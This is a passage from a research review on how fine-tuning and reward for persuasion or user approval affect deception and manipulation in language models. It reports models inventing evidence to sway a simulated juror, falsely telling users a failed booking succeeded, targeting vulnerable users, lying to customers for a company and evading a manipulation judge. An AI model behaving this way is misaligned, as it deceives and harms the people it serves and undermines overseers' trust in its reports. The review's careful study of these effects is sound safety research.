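Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they became harmful in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises later studies that found it after training on bad medical advice, bad financial advice and wrong mathematics. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) gives one interpretation, that the model takes on a consistent bad character instead of learning each bad habit separately.

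With correspondence, this could overcome the separation between writers. A model fine-tuned on pushy sales emails might learn that it is the sort of writer who takes advantage of people, and a small amount of manipulative text could then affect its advice on unrelated subjects.

Hu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on flawed answers makes a model deceptive. They used sets of 5,000 to 10,000 coding, mathematics and medical examples from research on persona vectors (patterns inside a model that correspond to character traits). Each set had a correct, a subtly flawed and a severely flawed version. They then ran the fine-tuned models on DeceptionBench, which has about 180 scenarios and checks whether a model's answer contradicts its own reasoning. The table gives the percentage of deceptive responses.

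| Model and subject | Correct answers | Subtly flawed | Severely flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 20.0% | 25.6% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 21.7% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | 17.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama's deception rate was 26.9 per cent and Qwen's was 21.1 per cent. Fine-tuning Llama on severely flawed medical answers had the largest effect. The paper's text gives the increase as "nearly 35%", which seems to be the final rate; the table shows a rise of 12.3 percentage points, or 55 per cent in relative terms. With 180 scenarios, the standard error of a difference is nearly 5 points, so this increase is probably real, but most of the smaller ones could be due to chance. More serious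 errors in the training data did not reliably cause more deception.

A second benchmark, MASK, gives larger differences that are harder to interpret. It puts a model under pressure to say something false and scores its honesty. On one part of the test, Llama scored 49.3 after training on good financial advice and 15.0 after training on severely flawed advice. But on another part, Qwen's score rose from 85.6 to 98.4 when severely flawed medical answers replaced correct ones. On a third part, fine-tuning Llama on harmless everyday instructions reduced its score from 70.8 to 29.2. So a lower score alone is not good evidence that a model has learned to deceive.

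### Small doses of flawed text

A company archive would contain some manipulation among a great deal of ordinary text. In their closest experiments to this case, Hu and colleagues mixed flawed medical answers into 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. According to the abstract, 1 per cent of flawed data was enough to reduce honesty by over 20 per cent. The main text attributes this result to Qwen, but the table it cites has no 1 per cent row and reports deception rates, not honesty scores.

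In the tables, Llama's honesty score was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 62.8 after training on ordinary examples alone, and 50.4 with 1 per cent of flawed answers mixed in. That last score is about 20 per cent lower than after ordinary training, but still slightly higher than the original model's. The text reports a decline of 8 per cent. With 2 per cent of flawed answers, the score was 31 per cent lower than after ordinary training, but the text gives "around 40%".

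The DeceptionBench results are irregular. Alpaca and Dolly are the two collections of ordinary instructions the researchers used, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

| Flawed answers, relative to ordinary data | Llama with Alpaca | Qwen with Alpaca | Qwen with Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 18.9% | 25.2% |
| 2% | – | 22.8% | 24.6% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% | 21.5% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% | 22.9% |
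| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% | 25.4% |
| 30% | 30.6% | – | 19.2% |
| 50% | 26.7% | – | 25.4% |

Deception rises steadily only for Qwen with Alpaca, and the pattern disappears when Dolly replaces Alpaca. These results don't support any threshold at which a small amount of bad text becomes dangerous. They also suggest the ordinary messages in an archive could matter as much as the manipulative ones.

Hu and colleagues also simulated a service that trains on its own conversations. A language model played people seeking therapy, such as an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wants to start drinking again, and rated Llama's replies. Some of these users were "biased", meaning they favoured replies that supported their harmful ideas. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations.

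With no biased users, the deception rate after training was 27.9 per cent. It was 30.5 per cent when a tenth of the users were biased, 28.8 per cent at a fifth, 33.5 per cent at half and 36.5 per cent when all of them were. The paper emphasises the result at a tenth, but that increase is well within the margin of error. The overall upward trend is more convincing, and suggests that training on conversations chosen for customer satisfaction could teach a model a milder form of the reward-driven deception found in negotiating agents, though these customers were simulated and a model wrote the replies.

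### Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured whether training made a model better at changing people's minds, which none of the experiments above did. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had modified to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages. First they fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories, because it still refused to write persuasively. Then they fine-tuned it on arguments from Anthropic's public dataset for persuasion research. Finally, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim to train it to prefer the one that had changed readers' minds more.

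The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to one of five groups. Each person gave their opinion on ten issues, such as whether the United States should abolish the penny, before and after reading a text about each one. The models adapted their texts to the reader's background and values.

| Text | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
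| Same model after training on arguments | 0.178 |
| Same model after preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on arguments increased the change in attitude by 73 per cent, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between the two groups (*d* = 0.30). Preference training added almost nothing (*d* = 0.03), though Dalmiere and colleagues point out that this does not prove it was useless. Calculated from their standard deviations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the extra change from preference training runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, and the upper end is over three-quarters of what argument training had added. Both stages also used the same dataset, so there may have been little left to learn.

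The study measures how well the model persuades, not whether it became more manipulative, and readers could have changed their minds because the arguments were better. It also has no group that read texts from a model trained on ordinary essays, so practice at writing essays may explain some of the gain. GPT-4 was no more persuasive than the neutral text, although other studies have found that it can be very persuasive, so the results may depend on the set-up. Still, a modest collection of public arguments was enough to make a small model more persuasive, so a company that wants a persuasive model may not need anyone's private messages.

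### Toxic text that made models easier to correct

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where including bad text in training helped, although the imitation hypothesis suggests that developers should remove it. The researchers pretrained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

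| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was at first more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every kind of correction. The difference after correction was slight with fine-tuning and large with preference training and steering. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding more than about 10 per cent of 4chan text to the training data reduced the benefit of steering.

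Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. Suppose that each concept *i* corresponds to a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1 in the network's internal space. They define the concept's entanglement as

*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*.

An entanglement value of 0 means a concept shares nothing with any other, and a value of 1 means it coincides with another. If toxicity is entangled with slang, for example, steering a model away from toxicity will also damage its use of slang. In a toy network, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. In the larger models, training on 4chan text made toxicity slightly easier to detect from their internal activity.

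Manipulation might not work the same way, because a model may not form as clear a concept of it. Toxic text is often recognisable from its wording, while a guilt trip may depend on a favour from three months earlier. Tice and colleagues did see a similar effect when they spread misaligned documents through pretraining, and the model behaved better after post-training. The documents they added late did not have this effect, which suggests that a developer can't count on it when adding an archive at the end.

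### Changing the register

Private messages also differ from most published text in register, the variety of language people use in a particular situation. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens each, mostly from a single register of public web text. Models trained on advertising and commercial sites were among the worst on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those trained on reviews and opinion blogs did surprisingly well. Adding discussion forums to a good mixture lowered its average score, though the forums also displaced some of the better text.

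None of the tests measured manipulation, but the same design could be used to study it if someone replaced the knowledge tests with a count of manipulative cues. A lot of persuasive text is also already public. The corpus contains about 421 billion tokens of English advertising and commercial text, around 14 times the rough estimate of 30 billion for the Spirit archive.

The test has to fit the register of the training text. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes nine models that received further training on either formal or informal Québec French. Grammar scores hardly changed. Informal text made all nine models better at understanding standard French expressions but made eight of them worse at Québec expressions, even though people use Québec expressions in casual speech. Someone who tested only standard French would have concluded that informal text helped. A model trained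 on private email could look harmless when tested on public speeches and still manipulate people in a long exchange of messages.

### Uptake and persistence with real correspondence

The results from Tice and colleagues allow an estimate of how much of the effect persists after post-training. Before post-training, the model trained with aligned documents throughout was 35.5 points ahead of the ordinary model on the article questions. Afterwards it was 21.7 points ahead, so about 61 per cent of the effect persisted. For misaligned documents added late in training, the difference fell from 28.8 points to 10.8, so about 38 per cent persisted. These estimates are rough because the prompts differed before and after post-training. When the researchers told the post-trained models that they were AI assistants, the 10.8-point difference shrank to 6.5 points.

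The effect can also disappear almost completely with further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after both models were trained on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The documents contained about 5 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used even in their late additions, so further training may erase the effect of a small archive more easily than that of a large one.

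The 4chan text made models worse before correction and better after it, as did the misaligned documents that were spread through pretraining. Multiplying prevalence, uptake and persistence cannot predict this reversal if all three are positive. Test results from before post-training may therefore be misleading about how an archive affects the finished assistant, even about whether it makes the assistant better or worse.

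How much a model learns from documents depends heavily on when it reads them. Misaligned documents added late in training raised misaligned choices by 28.8 points with about 0.5 billion tokens, while those spread throughout training raised them by 6.1 points with 5.5 billion. Before post-training, the late documents had about 50 times the effect per token. The Hubble models also retained planted texts better when the texts appeared late in training. Adding an archive in the last stages of training therefore carries a greater risk of both manipulation and leaks than mixing it in from the start.

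These figures may not carry over to real correspondence. The synthetic documents state what an AI did and why, with thousands of examples for each test question. A manager who writes "I know you won't let the team down" does not explain that she is using guilt, and her next email may be about something unrelated. A model probably learns less from such a message than from a document that explains the tactic. But a real thread can show whether the guilt worked.

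Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from scratch. At that rate, training two models to compare, one with private email and one with matched public text, would cost about $70,000. Some defunct startups' archives have sold for more than that, so cost is not the main obstacle to running the experiment.

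## Experiments that reward a model for persuading

Manipulation in language models may come mainly from training that rewards success, whatever text the model learned from. Carroll and colleagues expected incentives to account for much of it, and several teams have since tested this by rewarding models for selling, persuading or pleasing people. None of them added private correspondence to the training data, so any manipulation the reward produced did not require adding it.

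### Copying a sales exchange or rewarding it

Suppose a customer writes, "Looks good, but I need to ask my partner first." In the company's archive, one salesperson answered, "Of course. Shall I send her the figures?" Another answered, "I can only hold this price until five o'clock," which was untrue. A model trained to imitate the whole archive learns both answers. A model trained only on exchanges that ended in a sale favours whichever answer led to more sales. A model rewarded for each sale might also learn to write "Your partner has already agreed", which nobody in the archive wrote.

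The effect of selection compounds if the developer trains on the winning messages, collects new messages from the trained model and selects again. Let *p* be the share of messages that use a manipulative tactic, *a* the share of those that lead to a sale, and *b* the share of all other messages that do. If the model copies the mix of winners exactly, the odds that a message uses the tactic after *k* rounds are

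*p* / (1 − *p*) × (*a* / *b*)^*k*.

A tactic that starts at 2 per cent of messages and sells twice as often as the others reaches 4 per cent after one round of training, 40 per cent after five and 95 per cent after ten. Real training is less predictable, because customers may grow wary and the tactic may stop working.

### *Moloch's Bargain*

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For the pitches, they used 1,024 Amazon descriptions of electronics in training and another 1,024 in testing, and instructed the models to stay true to the descriptions. GPT-4o mini simulated the customers by playing 20 characters (the published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). Each character read two pitches, commented on them and chose one.

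The researchers compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing pitch and trains the model on the one that most customers preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what the customers thought, so its loss is

−log *p*(winning pitch | product) − Σ log *p*(comment *i* | product, both pitches),

where the sum runs over the 20 customers. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

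GPT-4o then checked the pitches for misrepresentation. In one example, the untrained model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material, and the model trained with text feedback called it "soft and flexible silicone", a detail missing from the product description.

| Model and method | Win rate against untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
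|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. The abstract's election figures come from different models as well as different methods. The 4.9-point gain in votes came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.4 points in votes.

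The relative rises also make small changes look large. Llama's 14 per cent amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and Llama's rate was the same before and after training in two of them. Qwen's rise from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, about five pitches, appeared in all three runs, but its sales barely increased. Sampling error could account for either change.

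The social media results are stronger. With text feedback, Qwen's win rate rose by 7.5 points, and the share of its posts containing figures absent from the source article rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. But Llama's share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, even though its posts also became more popular. When the researchers repeated the experiments with an audience described only by traits such as age and income, misrepresentation in sales again rose, by an average of 18 per cent, but disinformation in elections did not change on average.

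A check with real people supports the sales gain. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. The researchers treated the 925 choices as independent in their significance test, which overstates the certainty because the same people and pitches recur across choices. The check also provides little evidence about deception. If 2.6 per cent of pitches were misleading, that would be only one or two of the 49, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

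### The Old Bailey game

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. (They are a different team from the one that built the Hubble models.) They turned 1,221 historical trials at London's Old Bailey court into a game, keeping 100 for testing. The model acts as prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence easier to identify than in an open debate.

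After each turn the juror, played by another language model, states a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

*r* = *μ*₃ − *μ*₀ + 0.1*f*,

where *μ*₀ is the juror's probability at the start, *μ*₃ is the probability after the third turn, and *f* is a score for writing in the required format. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The instructions ask the prosecutor to be honest about what it presents, but the reward takes no account of honesty.

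The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before training, the smaller model raised the stubborn juror's probability by 0.49 on average, and the larger one by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9, and fabricated claims had risen from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence and "a public-house surveillance video", although the trials in the collection ended in 1913.

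Training against the stubborn juror led to more fabrication than training against the neutral one. The smaller model made a fabricated claim in 73 per cent of its games when trained against the neutral juror, and in nearly all of them when trained against the stubborn one. The habit also carried over to two settings the models had not trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to change their diet. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled in these settings.

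Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case and the prompt, and found that honest persuasion through logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. So were misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe, which had some of the strongest associations. The reward did not distinguish between these strategies, so training could strengthen whichever ones the model found most easily.

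The size of the increase depends on a juror that could not see the list and was told in its prompt that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. An invented witness was therefore as convincing as a real one, whereas a customer choosing invoicing software could call a reference to check the seller's claims. The count also leaves out time pressure and appeals to guilt, which are among the most common tactics in sales email, because the researchers classed them as acceptable.

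### Deception or hallucination

A fabricated claim is deceptive only if the model can tell that it is false. To test whether the models could tell, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each was true, given the evidence. They asked once as a plain question and once mid-trial, while the model was still acting as prosecutor.

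The researchers found that the model sometimes recognised its claim as false (deception) and sometimes took it for fact (hallucination). Claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that fabrication became more blatant. But when they gave the same claims to models from different points in training, the later models were worse at recognising them as false. All the models made more mistakes when acting as prosecutor.

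Extra training made the models almost perfect at identifying false claims, but they kept fabricating claims and used about as many forbidden strategies as before. A sales assistant trained to pass a fact-checking test could therefore still make things up.

### A penalty for manipulation

Instructions and good examples had only a temporary effect. Before any reinforcement learning, a list of permitted and forbidden strategies reduced the number of forbidden ones per game by 6 per cent in the smaller model and 14 per cent in the larger one. Fine-tuning on 614 clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini had a larger effect, but the models soon returned to forbidden strategies when training rewarded only the juror's belief.

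The most successful approach combined the list, the clean examples and a penalty in the reward,

*r* = *μ*₃ − *μ*₀ + 0.1*f* − 0.3*n*,

where *n* is the number of different forbidden strategies that a judging model found in the game. With a stubborn juror, three forbidden strategies cost as much as the prosecutor could gain by making the juror certain of guilt. After 200 steps, this combination had reduced forbidden strategies by 72 per cent in the smaller model and 60 per cent in the larger one.

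The penalty reduced the gain in persuasiveness. With it, the change in the juror's belief grew by 31 per cent for the smaller model and 48.5 per cent for the larger one, compared with about 76 and 132 per cent when the models were trained on belief alone. A firm that cares only about sales would have a reason to leave the penalty out.

The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than false or distorted claims, possibly because *n* counts each kind of strategy once, so after the first fabrication a model can add more without increasing the penalty. The measured improvement may also be overstated, because a single model played the juror, applied the penalty and judged the results. A trained prosecutor might have learned partly to write manipulation that this judge doesn't detect. People agreed with 95 per cent of the judge's decisions in a sample of 30 games, but they were reviewing its answers,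 not labelling the games independently.

### Training on users' approval

Customer-service models are more likely to learn from satisfaction scores than from a juror's beliefs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again.

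In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie about the booking but pushed the model towards a tactic that is harder to detect, which was to talk users out of travelling with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

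In another setting, users described harmful urges, and only some rewarded the model for encouraging those urges. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to identify them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Their small number offered little protection, because a model can please both groups by treating them differently. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

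Williams and colleagues tried to curb the harmful behaviour by adding established safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data. This had little effect on the behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The simulated users were more easily pleased than many real people would be, and the researchers did not run a trial with real users. They argue that the result would hold even if only a small minority of real users behaved this way.

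Private records could make such targeting easier. A paid annotator usually tells the model nothing about himself, so the model can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. A customer's messages may show that he is lonely, trusting or afraid of losing his job. If a company trains on those messages together with his ratings, the model can learn which tactics work on people like him, even if his name has been removed.

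### Bargaining for profit

A reward for profit can also make a model less honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had two models haggle over everyday goods such as rice and soap. The seller has a secret lowest price *v*ₛ and the buyer a secret highest price *v*ᵦ, which is always higher. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and a price. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint *p*, and their gains are

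seller: *p* − *v*ₛ; buyer: *v*ᵦ − *p*.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to increase its share of the total available gain. GPT-5.2 rated honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even at the speaker's own expense). Training as a buyer lowered the model's honesty score by 0.35, and training as a seller lowered it by as much as 0.72. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading.

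The reward strengthened a tendency to mislead that general training had already produced. In games where only one side knew the other's limit, all five models tested without this reward training had average dishonesty scores between 1.0 and 1.3 when playing the informed side, near the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. The uninformed side still usually got the better price.

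It is less clear that the extra profit came from dishonest wording. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and left only the prices, the trained buyer's advantage nearly vanished. The trained seller kept its price advantage but closed only 2.5 per cent of deals, compared with 63 per cent when it could also send messages. The messages mattered for both roles, but this test does not separate the effect of false claims from that of friendly ones. The honesty scores also depend on the judge. A second model, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but gave different absolute scores. For the human check, one of the researchers rated 20 games.

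### Support agents with a reason to lie

Customer service is closer to what companies buy correspondence for, and the evidence there is more mixed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models in eight kinds of dispute, such as refunds and debt collection. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model what the customer was owed. They scored it for lying only if it had answered correctly, so its false claims were less likely to come from ignorance.

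The model then received a private business goal that favoured the company, with no instruction to lie. On average, the models lied in about a quarter of the cases where the company owed the customer something. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. Without the business goal, each of the 16 models with reported results lied at most 2.1 per cent of the time. An incentive in the prompt can therefore make a model deceive customers without further training.

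The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own support conversations. The table shows how often the model lied under the business incentive when they rewarded the final outcome.

| Training | Outcome that favours the company | Outcome the customer is owed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 52% | 40% |
| Preference training | 50% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53% | 49% |

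Rewarding the company's preferred outcome did not clearly increase lying. Fine-tuning on conversations where customers got what they were owed reduced lying by 11 points (95 per cent interval 3 to 18). These results are evidence against the idea that every commercial reward makes a model lie more, and they suggest that a company could use its service logs to make an assistant more honest.

The experiment was small, however. Only 10 per cent of the original conversations had ended the way the company wanted, compared with 49 per cent for the honest outcome, which left the business training with fewer successes to learn from. Even training on conversations selected because they contained lies produced no clear increase, so the training may have been too weak to reveal one.

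Lying may also have earned less reward here than in the Old Bailey game, because the simulated customer could look up the company's policy and caught 68 per cent of the original model's lies. Across the 11 models that lied most, customers who began with more trust caught 32 per cent of lies, compared with 72 per cent for the least trusting. In an archive full of trusting customers, lies would more often lead to the outcome the company rewards.

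### Listeners who are not people

Most of these experiments trained the persuader against a language model playing a person, and language models do not change their minds for the same reasons people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models agreed only slightly with people about which arguments were persuasive. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotion. Training against them might reward invented evidence too much and appeals to guilt too little. A model that fabricates witnesses for a simulated juror might instead learn to use emotional pressure with real customers.

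Having people check the conversations doesn't always address this problem. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a 3-billion-parameter model more persuasive in settings built from public debates. Forty-five people reviewed conversations between two models and found the listening model's changes of opinion broadly reasonable. Their judgment makes the listener plausible, but doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded the reviewers. The reward was the listener's movement towards the desired position, so the gain in persuasiveness could have come from better arguments or from manipulation.

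### Outcomes in a company's records

Company records of real correspondence often show how customers responded, so developers can use them instead of simulated listeners. A developer can train a reward model on these records to estimate the chance of a sale from a conversation. That estimate can then serve as the reward for a sales assistant's messages, much as the marketing-email model learned from clicks.

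Such a reward can favour manipulation even when the manipulation had no effect. In an invented example, salespeople send a false deadline mostly to customers who have almost decided to buy. Sixty per cent of these customers buy, and would have bought anyway. Undecided customers get an ordinary reminder, and 20 per cent of them buy. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two groups will score the deadline as if it tripled sales. Randomised tests like those used for marketing email avoid this error, but ordinary correspondence is not randomised.

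The model's behaviour also depends on what the company counts as success. If the company records a sale but not a later refund, a false promise earns the full reward. If it rewards support agents for closing tickets, discouraging a customer from pursuing a claim can score as well as solving the problem. Subtracting refunds and repeat complaints from the reward would penalise some of this behaviour, but it would miss cases where customers never discover they were misled.

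### Room for a separate effect of private text

The experiments show that reward can increase manipulation without private correspondence, most clearly in the Old Bailey game and the training on user approval. They do not measure how much the training text contributes, because none of them compared models trained on private text with models trained on public text under the same reward. All the models had already been trained on large collections of human writing, and some fabricated or misled before being rewarded for it. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, training on flawed answers made some models less honest without any such reward, although the results were uneven.

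The effects of text and reward can also combine. In the formula for repeated selection, what the model has read sets the starting share *p*, and the reward multiplies the odds. If private text raised that share from 2 to 4 per cent, the tactic would appear in 57 per cent of messages after five rounds instead of 40 per cent, and in 98 per cent after ten rounds instead of 95 per cent. An effect of private text would therefore be easier to see after a few rounds of reward than after many, when it could be almost invisible.

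## How finished models behave in tests of manipulation and confidentiality

Tests of finished models come closest to what users experience, because people use an assistant only after its training is complete. These tests measure how often a model manipulates people or reveals what it was told in confidence, and how much its instructions affect this. The testers usually don't know what text the model was trained on, which limits what the results can show about the effect of training on private correspondence.

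### Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies that measured both Gemini 3 Pro's propensity to manipulate and how effective its manipulation was. The studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investment and health supplements.

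Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much of an imaginary sum to put into a risky fund. A control group then read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a model. Everyone else had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option. For roughly half of these people, the researchers told Gemini to pursue the goal without inventing facts or deceiving anyone, and for the rest they told it to use specific manipulative cues.

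The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt their surroundings. Another language model marked the cues in the conversations about public policy, the only subject on which the researchers had checked its judgement against people's. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal. This share is *R* in the proposed comparison of private and public text. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning others.

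The 8.8 per cent figure comes from conversations in which Gemini had a hidden goal and argued for one side of a political question throughout, so it is not a rate for ordinary use. When someone asks Gemini to fix a spreadsheet, it has nothing to hide and nobody to persuade. The experiment did not test Gemini without a goal, so the rate in that case is unknown. A sales assistant is closer to the experiment, because the company that deploys it may give it a goal that customers can't see. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, also cautions that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

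Errors by the judging model also matter more when the rate is low. If it wrongly marked 3 per cent of the clean replies, those mistakes would account for about a third of the 8.8 per cent.

The researchers measured efficacy by changes in belief and by actions. They recorded whether people moved further toward the goal or crossed the midpoint of the scale to reach it. They also offered people the chance to make a commitment, such as signing a petition, and to give up part of a bonus payment, such as by donating it.

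On public policy, Gemini changed more people's beliefs than the cards did. The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of cues but made no significant difference to how well Gemini persuaded. In the investment studies, where Gemini was most effective, the instruction increased only the share of people whose existing view became stronger. On health, Gemini changed more people's minds when it had the instruction. Without it, Gemini strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

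The link between individual cues and success was mixed. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's goal in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those that maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for the number they tested. Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, in which case the appeals would not have caused the failure. Still, the result fits the earlier finding by Shen and colleagues that flags for manipulative strategies barely predicted changes in belief.

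### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest trials of persuasion measured how persuasive models were and how accurate their factual claims were. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in opinion, on a 100-point scale, between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group, and they checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made.

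| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Choosing Llama models' replies with a reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 (newer GPT-4o) |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 | – |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | +3.50 | −12.53 |

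Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, much as a company might train a model on its successful sales threads. This made no significant difference to persuasion, but the models' claims became more accurate. The reward model instead predicted how much each of at least 12 draft replies would change the person's belief, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. This made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

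Dalmiere and colleagues found the reverse, with a large gain from fine-tuning on arguments and almost none from preference training. Their starting model had only just learned to write persuasively, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues started with models already trained for conversation. Imitation may help most when a model has little experience of the task. Hackenburg and colleagues also used conversations from other AI models, so their results don't show what imitating human salespeople would do.

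Information about the person had a small effect, at most one point in any version of the experiment. This is some evidence against the worry that private correspondence would make models much more persuasive by revealing people's characters. But the models received only people's opinions, their reasons and up to nine facts such as age and party. They did not receive anything like a long email history, which would show which requests a person had given in to before.

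The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and some of the extra claims were wrong. The errors themselves may not have made the models more persuasive. Telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points without making it more persuasive, but the test is weak because the increase was small.

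A study of private text that counted only false statements could mislead, because a model trained on informal messages might become less accurate without becoming more deceptive.

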